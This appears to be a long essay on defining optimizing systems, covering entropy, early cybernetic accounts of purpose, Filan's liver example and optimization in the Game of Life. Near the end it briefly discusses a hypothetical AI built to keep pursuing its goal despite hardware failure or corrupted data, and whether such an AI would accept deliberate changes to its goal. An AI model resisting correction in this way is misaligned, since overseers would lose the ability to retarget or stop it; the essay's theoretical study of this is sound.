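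$$\dot q = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot p = -kq - \gamma p$$

where $k$ depends on the steepness of the valley and $\gamma$ on the friction. The same sum of derivatives now gives $-\gamma$, so the volume shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\gamma t}$ and every trajectory ends at the bottom. Liouville's theorem doesn't apply to these equations, because the ball isn't isolated. The friction term stands in for an enormous number of molecules in the ball, the ground and the air, which the two equations leave out.

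Those molecules have more than enough room for the variety that the ball loses. Suppose a 1 kg ball could start anywhere along 10 meters of valley and ends within half a millimeter of the lowest point, on one side or the other. That narrows its position from 10 meters to 1 millimeter, a factor of 10,000, and since $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$, the narrowing amounts to about 13 bits. If the ball drops 1 meter on the way, it gives off 9.8 joules of heat. In surroundings at 300 K, or about 27 °C, this raises the entropy by

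$$\Delta S = \frac{mgh}{T} \approx \frac{9.8\ \text{J}}{300\ \text{K}} \approx 0.033\ \text{J/K}$$

Entropy measures how many microscopic states are compatible with a coarse description, such as a temperature and pressure. Each doubling of that number adds one bit of entropy, which is $k_B \ln 2$, or about $9.6 \times 10^{-24}$ J/K, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The ball's fall therefore adds about $3 \times 10^{21}$ bits. Counting the ball's speed as well as its position hardly affects the comparison, because narrowing the speed from a range of 4.4 meters per second to the thermal jitter of a 1 kg object accounts for only about 36 more bits.

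This increase is consistent with Liouville's theorem. The exact region of possible states keeps its volume, but it spreads through phase space in threads too fine for anyone to track. Someone who knows only the ball's position and the valley's temperature has to count every state compatible with them, and there are now far more such states.

The one-way bottle cap conflicts with the same theorem. If the room holds 30 cubic meters and the bottle one liter, trapping a molecule narrows its position by a factor of 30,000, or about 15 bits. A cap that did this for every molecule without giving off heat or using power would squeeze a large region of phase space into a small one. Flint counts as an optimizing system a container that evaporates water poured anywhere inside it and condenses it in one place. That container can work because condensing water releases heat.

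So convergence is possible only in chosen variables. Grouping microscopic states that share the same values of some chosen variables is called coarse-graining. If $x$ is the state of every particle and $\phi(x)$ is the position of the ball, the definition can require $\phi(x)$ to move from a wide range to a narrow one without requiring the same of $x$. Flint's descriptions are already coarse-grained, though he doesn't say so. He describes a tree by the arrangement of its atoms, which gives their positions but not their velocities, while Liouville's theorem applies to positions and velocities together.

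Some choices of variables are better than others. The position and speed of the ball, together with a friction term, are nearly enough to predict its later position and speed, so these variables have a rule $F$ of their own. Its position alone doesn't, since a ball halfway up the slope could be moving either way. Requiring variables that predict their own future would rule out many contrived descriptions, but the temperatures along the bar and the shape of the squeezed cap would still pass. (One can also add useless variables that always go to zero, which makes the basin look as large as one likes.)

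### The mushroom and the universe

One reader used entropy to argue that living things fail Flint's definition. In the reader's example, a mushroom grows in a closed chamber that at first contains only soil, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, the mushroom should be one too. But entropy increases as the mushroom grows, so the chamber's particles can be arranged in far more ways with a grown mushroom than with only the spores and their food. The target set is therefore larger than the set of starting states.

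A fungus that burns one gram of sugar releases about 16 kilojoules, which at 300 K corresponds to more than $5 \times 10^{24}$ bits of entropy, and each bit doubles the number of compatible states. If the basin includes the grown mushrooms as well as the spores, as Flint's basin for the tree includes full-grown trees, nearly all of the basin's states are already in the target set.

Flint concludes for this reason that the universe as a whole doesn't qualify as an optimizing system, or is at best an extremely weak case. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase, so the universe's target would be maximum disorder. But almost every possible configuration of the universe is already close to a uniform gas, and only the very rare ones with stars, galaxies and other structure lie outside the target set.

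A configuration of the universe picked at random would almost certainly be in the target set already, so Flint's reasoning seems better than the reply that a system is a strong optimizer if it brings nearly everything in its basin to the target. But he doesn't apply the same reasoning to the tree. He compares the universe's target set with its basin, as his definition requires, whereas he calls the tree's target set tiny because few of all the possible arrangements of the atoms contain a full-grown tree.

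A crude model of the metal bar shows how much depends on what one counts. In this model, the bar contains 1,000 packets of energy, each of which can be in the left or right half. The bar is "even" when between 450 and 550 packets are on the left.

| What one counts | Number of states | Share that are even |
|---|---|---|
| how many packets are on the left | 1,001 | about 10% |
| which half each packet is in | $2^{1000}$ | more than 99.8% |

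By the first count, the bar goes from a broad basin to a target set a tenth of its size. By the second, the bar was almost certain to be even from the start, so it fails to meet the definition for the same reason as the universe. A real bar has so many atoms that even arrangements make up practically 100% of the second count. Heat spreads along the bar because these arrangements are so numerous. This makes the bar converge under the first count, but it also makes the target set too large under the second.

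The universe would also meet the definition if we described it only by how evenly its matter is spread, because many starting values would then lead to a few final ones. To accept the mushroom and reject the universe, Flint would have to count shapes for the mushroom and particle states for the universe, and he gives no rule for choosing between them.

### Outside power and a time limit

Flint discusses a different problem with entropy. Every sealed chamber eventually decays, including the one with the building crew, so in a sense there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't find this very serious, since people say that a thermostat keeps a house at the right temperature without adding that both will one day decay. His two refinements are to supply outside power, which delays the decay, and to set a time limit, which leaves it out of consideration.

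The tree needs the first refinement from the beginning. Flint describes it as growing in a sealed cube of space, where it would die without sunlight. Light must be able to enter, and energy must also be able to leave, or the cube would keep getting hotter. The same is true of the building crew. Five resting people give off about 500 watts, which would warm 1,000 cubic meters of air in a perfectly insulated chamber by about one degree every half hour, if the walls and bricks absorbed none of the heat. Supplying more power would only make the chamber hotter.

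If heat can escape, the first refinement does more than prevent decay. Liouville's theorem applies to isolated systems, and a chamber that loses heat isn't isolated, so its contents can come to occupy less phase space as long as the surroundings occupy more. A pond does this when it freezes in winter, and a tree might do it when it builds wood from air and water. But the abstract of Flint's essay requires a closed system, and a system that loses heat isn't closed. An observer also has to decide where the tree ends and its surroundings begin.

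The time limit is another way to deal with decay. Dovetail raises the same issue for ergodic systems, in which almost every trajectory eventually visits all parts of the state space and spends time in each in proportion to its size. If the target set makes up a millionth of the space, the system will spend only a millionth of its time there in the long run, so it can never settle there. Dovetail concludes that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory, which fits a definition that only follows the system up to a chosen time.

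But a time limit doesn't solve the problem of the shrinking basin, because Liouville's theorem holds at every moment. The set of possible states of an isolated chamber with a mushroom in it has the same phase-space volume after an hour as after a billion years. Whatever time limit Flint chose, someone would still have to decide to count the shape of the mushroom and ignore the motion of the molecules around it.

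## Earlier accounts of purpose as robust convergence

Tests much like Flint's date to the 1940s, when engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to say what it means for a thing to have a purpose. They wanted one account that covered animals, machines and growing embryos and didn't require a future goal to cause the behavior that leads to it. They soon ran into the problem of a marble that settles in a bowl, which is the same problem as Flint's ball in a valley. Some of the conditions they tried have no counterpart in Flint's definition.

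### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it was the source of Wiener's idea that a purposeful system acts to shrink the gap between the present state and a goal.

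Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this idea into a classification of behavior. In passive behavior, all the energy comes from an immediate outside input, as with a thrown stone. In active behavior, the object itself supplies the energy. Only active behavior can be purposeful. Behavior is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event.

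The paper's condition about energy, which Flint's definition lacks, seems to exclude the marble, whose only energy came from someone lifting it. One could reply that a lifted marble stores energy much as a battery does. But the condition also excludes too much. The paper lists a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a gull that glides to its nest would have no purpose in doing so.

The clearest cases of purpose involve negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next, as when a torpedo steers by signals from its target. A clock isn't purposeful, because its movement leads to no final condition. It can still meet Flint's definition if the target set is the pendulum's usual swing.

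Feedback can also prevent convergence. Suppose a device corrects a fraction $k$ of its error at each step, so that an error $e$ becomes $(1-k)e$. If $k$ is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily. If $k$ is between 1 and 2, the device overshoots but settles, and if $k$ is above 2, it overshoots by more each time. The square-root program with a step size of 0.2 has $k = 3.2$ near its answer, which is why it never settled there. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such swings to those of patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

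"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also includes purposeful acts that have no feedback while they are under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal to correct the movement, so all the guidance must come from the frog before the strike begins. Similarly, nothing corrects the answer of Wentworth's algebraic solver. Flint's definition excludes both cases. Under the 1943 classification, the snake's strike is purposeful but not "teleological", a word that is reserved for purpose under feedback.

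### Ashby's ultrastable system

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a nervous system could find the right feedback for itself. *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes a system with two loops, which Ashby called ultrastable. The first loop links the organism and its surroundings under a fixed rule. The second responds to an "essential variable", such as body temperature, that must stay within limits. If the variable leaves those limits, some parameter of the rule jumps to a new value, and the jumps continue until the variable stays within them.

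In a small example, a dial with three settings determines the number by which an error is multiplied at each step. After every third step, the system checks whether the error is within 10 of zero and moves the dial if it isn't. The error starts at 4.

| Dial setting | Next three errors | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A (multiply by 1.5) | 6, 9, 13.5 | outside the limits, so the dial moves to B |
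| B (multiply by −1.2) | −16.2, 19.4, −23.3 | outside the limits, so the dial moves to C |
| C (multiply by 0.5) | −11.7, −5.8, −2.9 | inside the limits, so the dial stays at C |

From here the error shrinks towards zero. If someone rewires the dial so that A and C swap effects, the error grows past its limits, the dial moves from C to A, and the error shrinks again.

Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as four linked units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents able to resist outside disturbances. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, it came to rest only when its behavior kept the critical variable within limits.

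The design suits the two kinds of disturbance that Ashby thought organisms face. Di Paolo (2006) summarizes these as frequent small pushes to the main variables and occasional jumps in the parameters. Flint's definition doesn't separate the two. If the description includes the dial, the example is an ordinary optimizing system in which many pairs of error and setting lead to an error of zero. The definition then doesn't distinguish a system that recovers under a fixed rule from one that recovers by finding a new rule. Finding a new rule is a crude form of learning, which Kosoy thought Flint had left out.

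The search is very crude because the system tries settings blindly. Twenty dials with three settings each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Ashby's solution was to build a large system from ultrastable parts. If each of the twenty dials could settle separately, the system would have at most 60 settings to try.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked at how a response fits the circumstances instead of how a system moves over time. Let $c$ be an earlier event that could have gone several ways, $e(c)$ the circumstances it produces, and $r(c)$ the response it produces. The response is "directively correlated" with the circumstances, with respect to a goal, if three things hold:

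1. Changing $c$ changes both $e$ and $r$.
2. For every value of $c$ in some range, $e(c)$ and $r(c)$ together bring about the goal.
3. Circumstances from one value of $c$ combined with the response from another don't bring it about.

For a torpedo, $c$ could be the turn a ship begins to make. The turn determines where the ship will be and, through the ship's sound, the torpedo's course. The torpedo turns the same way as the ship, and would miss if it turned the other way.

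This definition handles the case that troubled Wentworth. His solver minimizes $x^2 - 6x$ by writing 3, and it would have written 4 for $x^2 - 8x$. The coefficient is $c$, the function to minimize is $e$, and the answer is $r$. Each answer would be wrong for the other function, so all three conditions hold. A program that always writes 3 fails the first condition, although Flint's definition does not distinguish it from the solver.

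But directive correlation brings back a division, because someone has to choose one variable as the response and another as the circumstances. The three conditions treat the two variables alike, so they don't identify which one is the response. The conditions also fail to exclude the marble. If $c$ is the point of release, the marble's position and the force on it always fit each other, and the wrong force for a given position wouldn't take the marble to the bottom.

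### Nagel's three conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the best-known version of this approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in his 1977 lectures, *Teleology Revisited*. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, set out his conditions for a goal-directed system:

1. Plasticity: the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points.
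2. Persistence: within limits, the system adjusts its behavior when something inside or outside it threatens to prevent the goal.
3. Independence: within limits, the value of one controlling variable at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

Nagel's main example is the water content of blood, which stays near 90%. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

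Plasticity corresponds to Flint's broad basin, and persistence to his clause about perturbations. Flint's definition has no condition like independence, which Nagel took from Sommerhoff to exclude cases like the marble. Nagel considered accepting such cases, as Flint and Dovetail later did, but objected that "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and become superfluous.

### The marble and the thermostat

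If a marble of mass $m$ lies a small distance $x$ from the center of a round bowl of radius $r$, the force on it towards the center is about $mgx/r$. The displacement fixes the force, so the two are not independent and the marble fails Nagel's test. A thermostat seems to pass, because if someone cuts the wire between it and the heater, the room can be at any temperature with the heater on or off. Nagel made the same argument about the governor of a steam engine, whose arms can spread to any width at any engine speed when nothing connects them to the engine.

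But the thermostat passes the test only if its wire is cut. While it works, the heater is on whenever the room is cold, and that dependence makes it a thermostat. If the test allows changes to the thermostat, it should also allow changes to the marble and its bowl. Turning the bowl upside down makes the force at the same displacement $x$ point away from the center. The force on the marble depends on the bowl's shape as well as the law of gravity, just as the heater's state depends on the wiring as well as the laws of electricity.

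Bedau makes this objection by shattering the bowl, and he also tests other readings of the condition.

| Proposed requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes if the temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
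| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The blood system fails, because kidneys and muscles respond to the blood and not to each other |
| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Working goal-directed systems fail, because they balance the two |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |
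| The link from disturbance to restoration is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if someone adds enough machinery to it |

The independence condition therefore fails. It also depends on what people know, because Nagel's variables need only lack a fixed connection under known laws, as Suppes (2012) notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Nagel had pointed out in 1961 that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction had an objective basis. Okasha raises the same doubt about the whole debate, whose participants mostly assumed that goal-directedness was a real category in nature and that they already knew which things belonged to it.

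Bedau argues that the marble has no goal because its behavior is of no value to anything. If an animal's organ of balance contained a marble-like object in a bowl, the organ would serve a purpose even though the object moved exactly as the marble does. If he is right, no condition on the configuration space, the rule and the target set is enough to define purpose. A defender of the systems approach could answer that the whole animal, unlike the marble, has a structure that makes it goal-directed. Bedau replies that a marble-like system inside a complicated solar system would still have no goal, but this shows only that the relevant structure is not complexity. His proposal also requires identifying beings with interests first, which gives up much of what Flint hoped to gain by starting from physics.

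### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a relation to another object, so a torpedo searching for a ship that isn't there would have no goal. The natural reply is that the torpedo has the capacity to hit a ship, and would have done so if one had been there.

Flint can give a similar reply by placing every configuration without a ship outside the basin. But a torpedo in an empty sea eventually runs out of fuel and sinks, from many starting points and despite most disturbances. Under his definition, lying on the sea floor is therefore also a target of the torpedo, and nothing marks this outcome as a failure. Bedau notes more generally that a broken system may be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state.

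Scheffler's other objection was that the same behavior can fit several goals. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton change their depth over the day. This keeps the light around them roughly constant, and Wright thought it also kept their oxygen supply constant (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators). Wright's reply was to experiment with artificial light, which separates the light from whatever usually accompanies it. If the plankton follow the lamp, their goal is the light rather than the benefit that usually comes with it.

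An experiment like this works only when the candidate goals can be separated. A system that converges on a set $T$ also converges on any larger set containing $T$, and no perturbation can bring it into $T$ while keeping it out of the larger set. Flint's definition allows any such set as a target if it is small enough compared with the basin.

### Direction from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea proposed in 2012 that plasticity and persistence have a common source. On his account, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, or field, that directs it. For example, the sound of a ship fills the water around a torpedo, so the torpedo can detect it from many starting points and again after straying. McShea called such systems "upper-directed".

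McShea later added a condition about freedom. In *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea, 2016), goal-directedness arises when a thing is partly free to wander under local influences and partly directed by the field. This might exclude a marble in a steep bowl, which has little freedom, but a marble in a wide, shallow dish on a windy day has more. The condition therefore makes a marble's goal-directedness a matter of degree rather than ruling it out.

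McShea and Flint agree that the torpedo alone is the wrong thing to study. But McShea divides the whole system into a field and something inside it, whereas Flint's definition doesn't specify where the direction comes from. The field isn't the only source of direction, since Babcock and McShea grant that mechanisms inside a sea turtle's brain are critical when it returns to the beach where it hatched.

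They also describe flatworms that grow a head at each end after a change to an electrical field in their bodies. Each time someone cuts off both ends, the worm grows two heads again. The worm's target shape changed without any genetic change, so a grown organism can be easier to retarget than Flint's remarks about the tree's leaves suggest.

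## Finding the part that does the optimizing

A building site can qualify as an optimizing system under Flint's definition without anyone identifying the builders. Anyone who wants to inspect, correct or switch off the part that does the optimizing still has to find it. Flint doubts that such a part exists in general, and he supports this with an example from the 2018 essay in which Daniel Filan described the bottle cap.

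### The liver and the bank balance

Filan objected to definitions under which a thing optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the thing, or with the thing behaving at random. Under these definitions, his liver optimizes his bank balance, because without a working liver he would die and earn nothing, and he finds it hard to imagine anything else his liver could do that would leave him much richer. But a liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, and it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

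Flint treats the person and the whole economy as one system. The basin contains the configurations in which a healthy person wants to make money, and the target set contains those in which that person's bank balance is high. The whole is an optimizing system because the person can get around many obstacles. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint holds that there is, in general, no answer to whether it is the part doing the optimizing. He compares the question to asking which part of a planet-and-star system does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is the true source of a car's motion.

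Filan replied that his question does have an answer. He thinks a liver is an optimizer of something, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body's internal conditions steady, but he doesn't think it is an optimizer of income.

The comparison with the planet helps Flint less than it seems to, because we can answer the question of which body does the orbiting. A planet and its star both circle their common center of mass, and the lighter one makes the wider circle. The Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth, so if the two were alone, the Earth's circle would be about 333,000 times as wide as the Sun's.

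One can also defend Filan's answer by varying the circumstances. If the person loses a job, their brain and hands start doing something different, but their liver carries on as before. If they drink a bottle of wine, the liver responds. Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires the response to change with the circumstances, and the liver meets this condition for blood chemistry but not for income. We can use this test to decide whether a part is optimizing for a goal once someone has named both, but not to find the part from scratch. Flint may have meant to rule out only the latter.

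One of Filan's readers proposed looking at what lies between the liver and the bank balance. The liver affects the balance only through the person's health, so "health optimizer" is the better description. The reader saw that this approach also needs some preference for simple descriptions. The liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions, so without that preference, everything would end up described as an optimizer of its own immediate effects.

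### Looking for the fragile part

Flint's example of high duality, a robot and a vase, suggests a way to find the optimizer, which might be the part that is fragile while the rest is robust.

Wentworth liked this idea at first and then found a counterexample. Suppose someone builds an AI that pursues its goal even if a server fails or the data on a disk becomes corrupted, and perhaps even if its code contains small bugs. This AI still does the optimizing, but it isn't fragile. Flint agreed that duality isn't a good measure of whether a system contains something like an AI. He thought most current systems score highly because they run on hardware that their surroundings mostly don't disturb, and he saw every reason to move beyond such designs.

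Even simple redundancy makes the search fail. If a robot has three copies of its control program and acts on their majority vote, altering any one copy makes no difference, so someone who tests one part at a time will miss all three.

The search can also pick out the wrong part. A robot can still deliver a vase that has been shifted, but not one that has been smashed with a hammer. In the square-root program, $x$ is the thing being optimized, but fewer than 2% of floating-point numbers lead to a root. Someone who overwrote $x$ with random bits would nearly always ruin the calculation and might mistake $x$ for a delicate part of the engine. If they tried only values between 0.1 and 15, the calculation would never fail. Which part looks fragile therefore depends on which changes one tries and how one counts them.

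Whether we find a part that does the optimizing also depends on the scale at which we look. Flint found no engine in his tree because he looked inside it, at the DNA and the cells. But his cube of space also contains soil and air. Moving the soil around doesn't stop the growth, but shredding the seedling does, so at this larger scale the whole tree is the fragile part. A reader of Flint's essay similarly argued that a tree grows branches towards light and roots towards water, and that the lack of a separate optimizing part inside it doesn't show that the tree as a whole isn't an agent.

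Another reader suggested a measure from information theory that scores a part by how well its present state predicts its next one, after accounting for what the surroundings already predict. A robot's atoms would score well. But this measure picks out things that sustain their own state, and many of them, such as a clock, don't optimize anything around them the way a robot does when it moves a vase.

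### The rules of Life

Tests like these would be easier to judge in a world small enough to calculate. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar chose the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It has no players. It takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. At every step, all cells follow the same rules:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive.
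- A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive.
- Every other cell dies or stays dead.

Three small patterns matter here, with O for a live cell and a dot for a dead one.

```
Block      Glider      Eater

O O        . O .       O O . .
O O        . . O       O . O .
           O O O       . . O .
                       . . O O
```

The block and the eater don't change if nothing else is near them. The glider changes shape, but after four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal.

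Life suits the question because its rules apply to every cell alike and don't separate an agent from its environment. Each state also has only one possible future. The rules alone don't settle what an eater would do in different surroundings, because the board contains only the eater's actual surroundings.

### Patterns, contexts and masks

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, supply the missing operation. They call any state of the board a pattern. A pattern $p$ with finitely many live cells plays the part of the agent, and another pattern $c$, the context, plays the part of the environment. A third pattern, the mask $m$, marks the hole in the context where the agent goes. Putting $p$ into $c$, which they call instantiation, produces the board

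$$c(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m(i,j) \text{ is true} \\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default, the mask covers the live cells of $p$ and every cell that touches one of them.

A target, or "property", is a set $P$ of board states. Let $F$ be one step of Life. The pattern $p$ is "robust for $P$ within $C$" if, for every context $c$ in the set $C$, there is some number of steps $n$ with

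$$F^n(c(p)) \in P$$

The contexts in $C$ take the place of Flint's perturbations. A pattern $p$ seems more like an optimizing system as $C$ grows, because it works in more varied contexts, and as $P$ shrinks, because it does something more specific. The basin of attraction of $p$ for $P$ is the largest $C$ that works, which is the same remedy as for the bottle cap.

One can also fix $C$ and look for the smallest $P$, which Krakovna and Kumar call a minimal property. They connect it with a "behavioral objective", a goal that a system appears to pursue in a given set of situations.

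These definitions require only that the board reach $P$ at some point, whereas Flint requires it to stay there. This has odd results for minimal properties. A blinker, three live cells in a row, alternates between lying flat and standing upright. On an otherwise empty board it reaches both states, so "flat" and "upright" are each a minimal property, and the blinker has two conflicting objectives. Any pattern also reaches its own starting state in zero steps. Krakovna and Kumar note that requiring the board to stay in $P$ is equivalent to requiring it to reach $P$ if one uses only properties that a board never leaves after entering them.

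They leave open how to measure size. One could count the states in $P$, count the live cells in those states, or use the length of the shortest program that describes $P$, but they don't think any of these is clearly right.

### The block, the glider and the eater

Krakovna and Kumar match each pattern to one of Flint's examples. The block corresponds to the bottle cap and the glider to the satellite, and neither counts as an optimizing system. The eater corresponds to the ball in a valley, and it does count. They add a hypothetical "mobile eater" that moves around searching for patterns to consume, which corresponds to the valley with a robot.

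If someone removes one cell from the block, the remaining three each have two live neighbors and survive. The empty corner has three live neighbors, so it comes alive again, restoring the block in one step. The effect of adding a live cell depends on where it goes.

| Position of the added cell | Number of positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| against a side of the block | 8 | everything dies within 4 steps |
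| touching only a corner | 4 | a stable five-cell pattern, the boat |
| one empty cell away from a side and level with the block | 8 | a stable six-cell pattern, the beehive |
| one empty cell away from a side but one row or column off | 8 | everything dies within 5 steps |
| anywhere else | unlimited | the added cell dies at once and the block is unharmed |

So the block recovers from all but 28 single-cell changes on the infinite board. The formal definition doesn't cover all of these changes. With the default mask, the 12 cells that touch the block belong to the hole, and instantiation overwrites whatever the context had there. The first two rows of the table therefore cannot arise, and only 16 positions of a lone live cell are harmful. If the mask covered only the block's own four cells, all 28 positions would be harmful. With either mask, contexts differ only outside the mask, so none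 can begin with a cell missing from the block. The definition therefore tests how the surroundings affect a pattern, not how the pattern responds to direct damage.

Krakovna and Kumar see an advantage in this, since a context can include a disturbance that is already on its way, such as a glider that will hit the pattern ten steps later. But they grant that there are probably outside interventions that no context can reproduce.

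The last row of the table shows a difficulty. Let $P$ contain only the board with just the block, and let $C$ be all boards with the block and one extra live cell in a harmless position. The block is robust for $P$ within $C$, so many starting states lead to the same end state. Krakovna and Kumar had the same problem with the empty board, which they first listed as an optimizing system because small groups of cells on it die out. They withdrew the example when they realized that any finite pattern is just as robust to cells that cannot survive on their own, since a definition that includes every finite pattern isn't very interesting.

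That correction removes the example but leaves the definition unchanged. One reader suggested that the empty region and a distant pattern are two independent optimizing systems, because neither can affect the other before the stray cells have died. Another simple repair would be to discount any context whose live cells die out even when the hole contains only dead cells. This would exclude a lone cell far from the block, which dies with or without the block, but not a glider, which travels forever on an empty board unless something like an eater stops it.

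The post also originally described the eater as robust to spaceships (patterns that travel) moving in its direction. A reader pointed out that it works only for gliders, and only for those on a particular diagonal. Krakovna and Kumar changed "spaceships" to "gliders", but they still refer to gliders traveling in the direction of the eater, which is too broad. Larson (2001) had already noted in *Proposal to Search for Robustness in Conway's Game of Life* that a glider must approach from a certain direction and at a certain angle for the eater to work properly. The reader wondered whether the glider also has to be at the right stage of its four-step cycle. It doesn't, because a waiting eater never changes, so two gliders on the same path differ only in when they arrive.

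With the path specified, the eater behaves as Krakovna and Kumar intend. A glider on that path can start any distance away, so there are infinitely many contexts, and all of them end with the eater alone on the board. That single state is the minimal property. The basin is larger still, because it also includes patterns that would have died out without help. (The post had first equated the basin with the gliders, and Krakovna and Kumar corrected this as well.)

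The glider doesn't count as an optimizing system if its target is a fixed path, because a collision can send it elsewhere and nothing brings it back. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. If the target is any board with a glider somewhere on it, the boards produced by the second group are in the basin. As with Flint's satellite, whether the glider counts depends on the target chosen.

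### Changing a pattern's target

Krakovna and Kumar find duality hard to distinguish from retargetability, and they define only retargetability. A pattern $p$ is retargetable for a set $G$ of possible goals if there is a set of contexts $C$ such that, for every property $P$ in $G$, some small change to $p$ gives a pattern that is robust for $P$ within $C$.

The paper's first example is a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders forever. Each of its four possible goals is a glider in a different quadrant of the board, and rotating the gun switches between them. A rotation is a small change when measured by the length of its description, though it may alter nearly every cell. The other example is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer that reads its input from a tape. The goals are the outputs it could produce, and changing the input selects among them.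 This change is small by every measure considered in the paper.

Both examples use easy contexts, in which nothing else on the board moves and nothing overlaps with the machine or the gun's line of fire. This matters because Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability and robustness conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, some contexts may contain a glider that makes that change. The Turing machine, for example, isn't robust to contexts that alter its input. Wentworth's durable AI would face a similar problem, because its designers would want it to ignore accidental changes to its goal but perhaps accept deliberate ones.

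### Patterns that repair themselves

Nobody has built the mobile eater, and even much weaker kinds of robustness are hard to find in Life. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed many self-maintaining patterns in various ways and found that resilience was rare. An expert on Life who commented on Krakovna and Kumar's post explained that changing almost anything usually makes the whole pattern explode into debris. He said nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a single-cell change regardless of which cell was changed. The block is a promising candidate, but it fails because of its 28 exceptions.

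No such pattern seems to have turned up since. LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of Life, doesn't include this question in its list of open problems, *Problem*, but it lists two close relatives as unsolved. One is whether some bounded pattern can destroy any single glider that hits it, from any direction, without lasting change to itself. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, $C$ would contain every approach by one glider, instead of the few that an eater can handle. The other, which Conway posed in 1972, is whether a bounded pattern can keep its central cell from ever changing, no matter what surrounds it, so that $C$ would contain every possible context.

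The same commenter sketched a solution to the glider problem. A pattern could surround itself with a wall that collapses predictably wherever a glider hits it, which would trigger machinery inside to rebuild it. Such a pattern would be a small example of Wentworth's durable AI, an engine that repairs its own outer parts.

### A cut made once

Asking what a pattern would do in another context requires specifying which cells belong to it, and the mask does this. This brings back the division that Flint dropped, but in a weaker form. A Cartesian boundary holds at every step, whereas a mask applies only once, at the start. Krakovna and Kumar told a reader who asked whether the mask follows a moving agent that it has no role after that, because the board then evolves under the ordinary rules. After 12 steps, all of a glider's live cells have left the masked area. Anvils and psychedelic mushrooms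 pose no special problem, because anything can hit the pattern, absorb it or rewrite it.

The drawback is that the definition provides no way to find the agent again later. Krakovna and Kumar say that this would need a reverse operation, possibly with its own mask, which they haven't worked out. The definition also doesn't specify how to choose the first mask. One could search for optimizers by trying many masks on the same board and looking for a small region that reaches the same target in many contexts. Half an eater would do badly in such a search, because most contexts don't contain the other half.

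Instantiating a part in a new context is a kind of transplant, so Filan's question can be put in terms of liver transplants. A donated liver clears toxins from any recipient's blood, but it helps the recipient earn money only if the recipient has a job or can find one. The liver is therefore robust for both targets if $C$ contains only employed people, but only for clean blood if $C$ contains patients of every kind. This supports Filan's "no" and shows why the question is confusing when one thinks of a single working person, whose liver does both.

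### Altering one region at a time

Dovetail's glossary page on optimization proposes a test that doesn't require a second context. The test compares two states of a system that differ only within one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, Dovetail considers this good evidence for attributing the optimization to that region.

The eater passes the test, since the glider flies on if dead cells replace the eater. But the glider passes too, because moving it to a path where the eater can't destroy it alters only the glider's region and also prevents the board from clearing. Overwriting $x$ with 23 in the square-root program makes the guesses grow without limit, so $x$ passes as well. Any variable will pass if changing it can move the system out of the basin, whether the variable belongs to the optimizer or to the thing being optimized.

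The test also gives the wrong answer for the liver. Replacing a healthy liver with a failed one, with everything else unchanged, ends the person's income. By this test, the liver does part of the money-making, as do the heart, the lungs and the air in the room. Filan considered this conclusion absurd.

Dovetail doesn't claim that the test is sufficient, and warns that one could construct systems in which altering any single part leads to optimization but altering a larger group of parts does not. The robot with three voting programs has roughly this structure, because it keeps working if it loses any one program but not if it loses two. Dovetail also notes that a region may stop being an optimizer if someone moves it or changes its surroundings, and suggests measuring its robustness by how much change it tolerates. This makes the test similar to Krakovna and Kumar's set of contexts.

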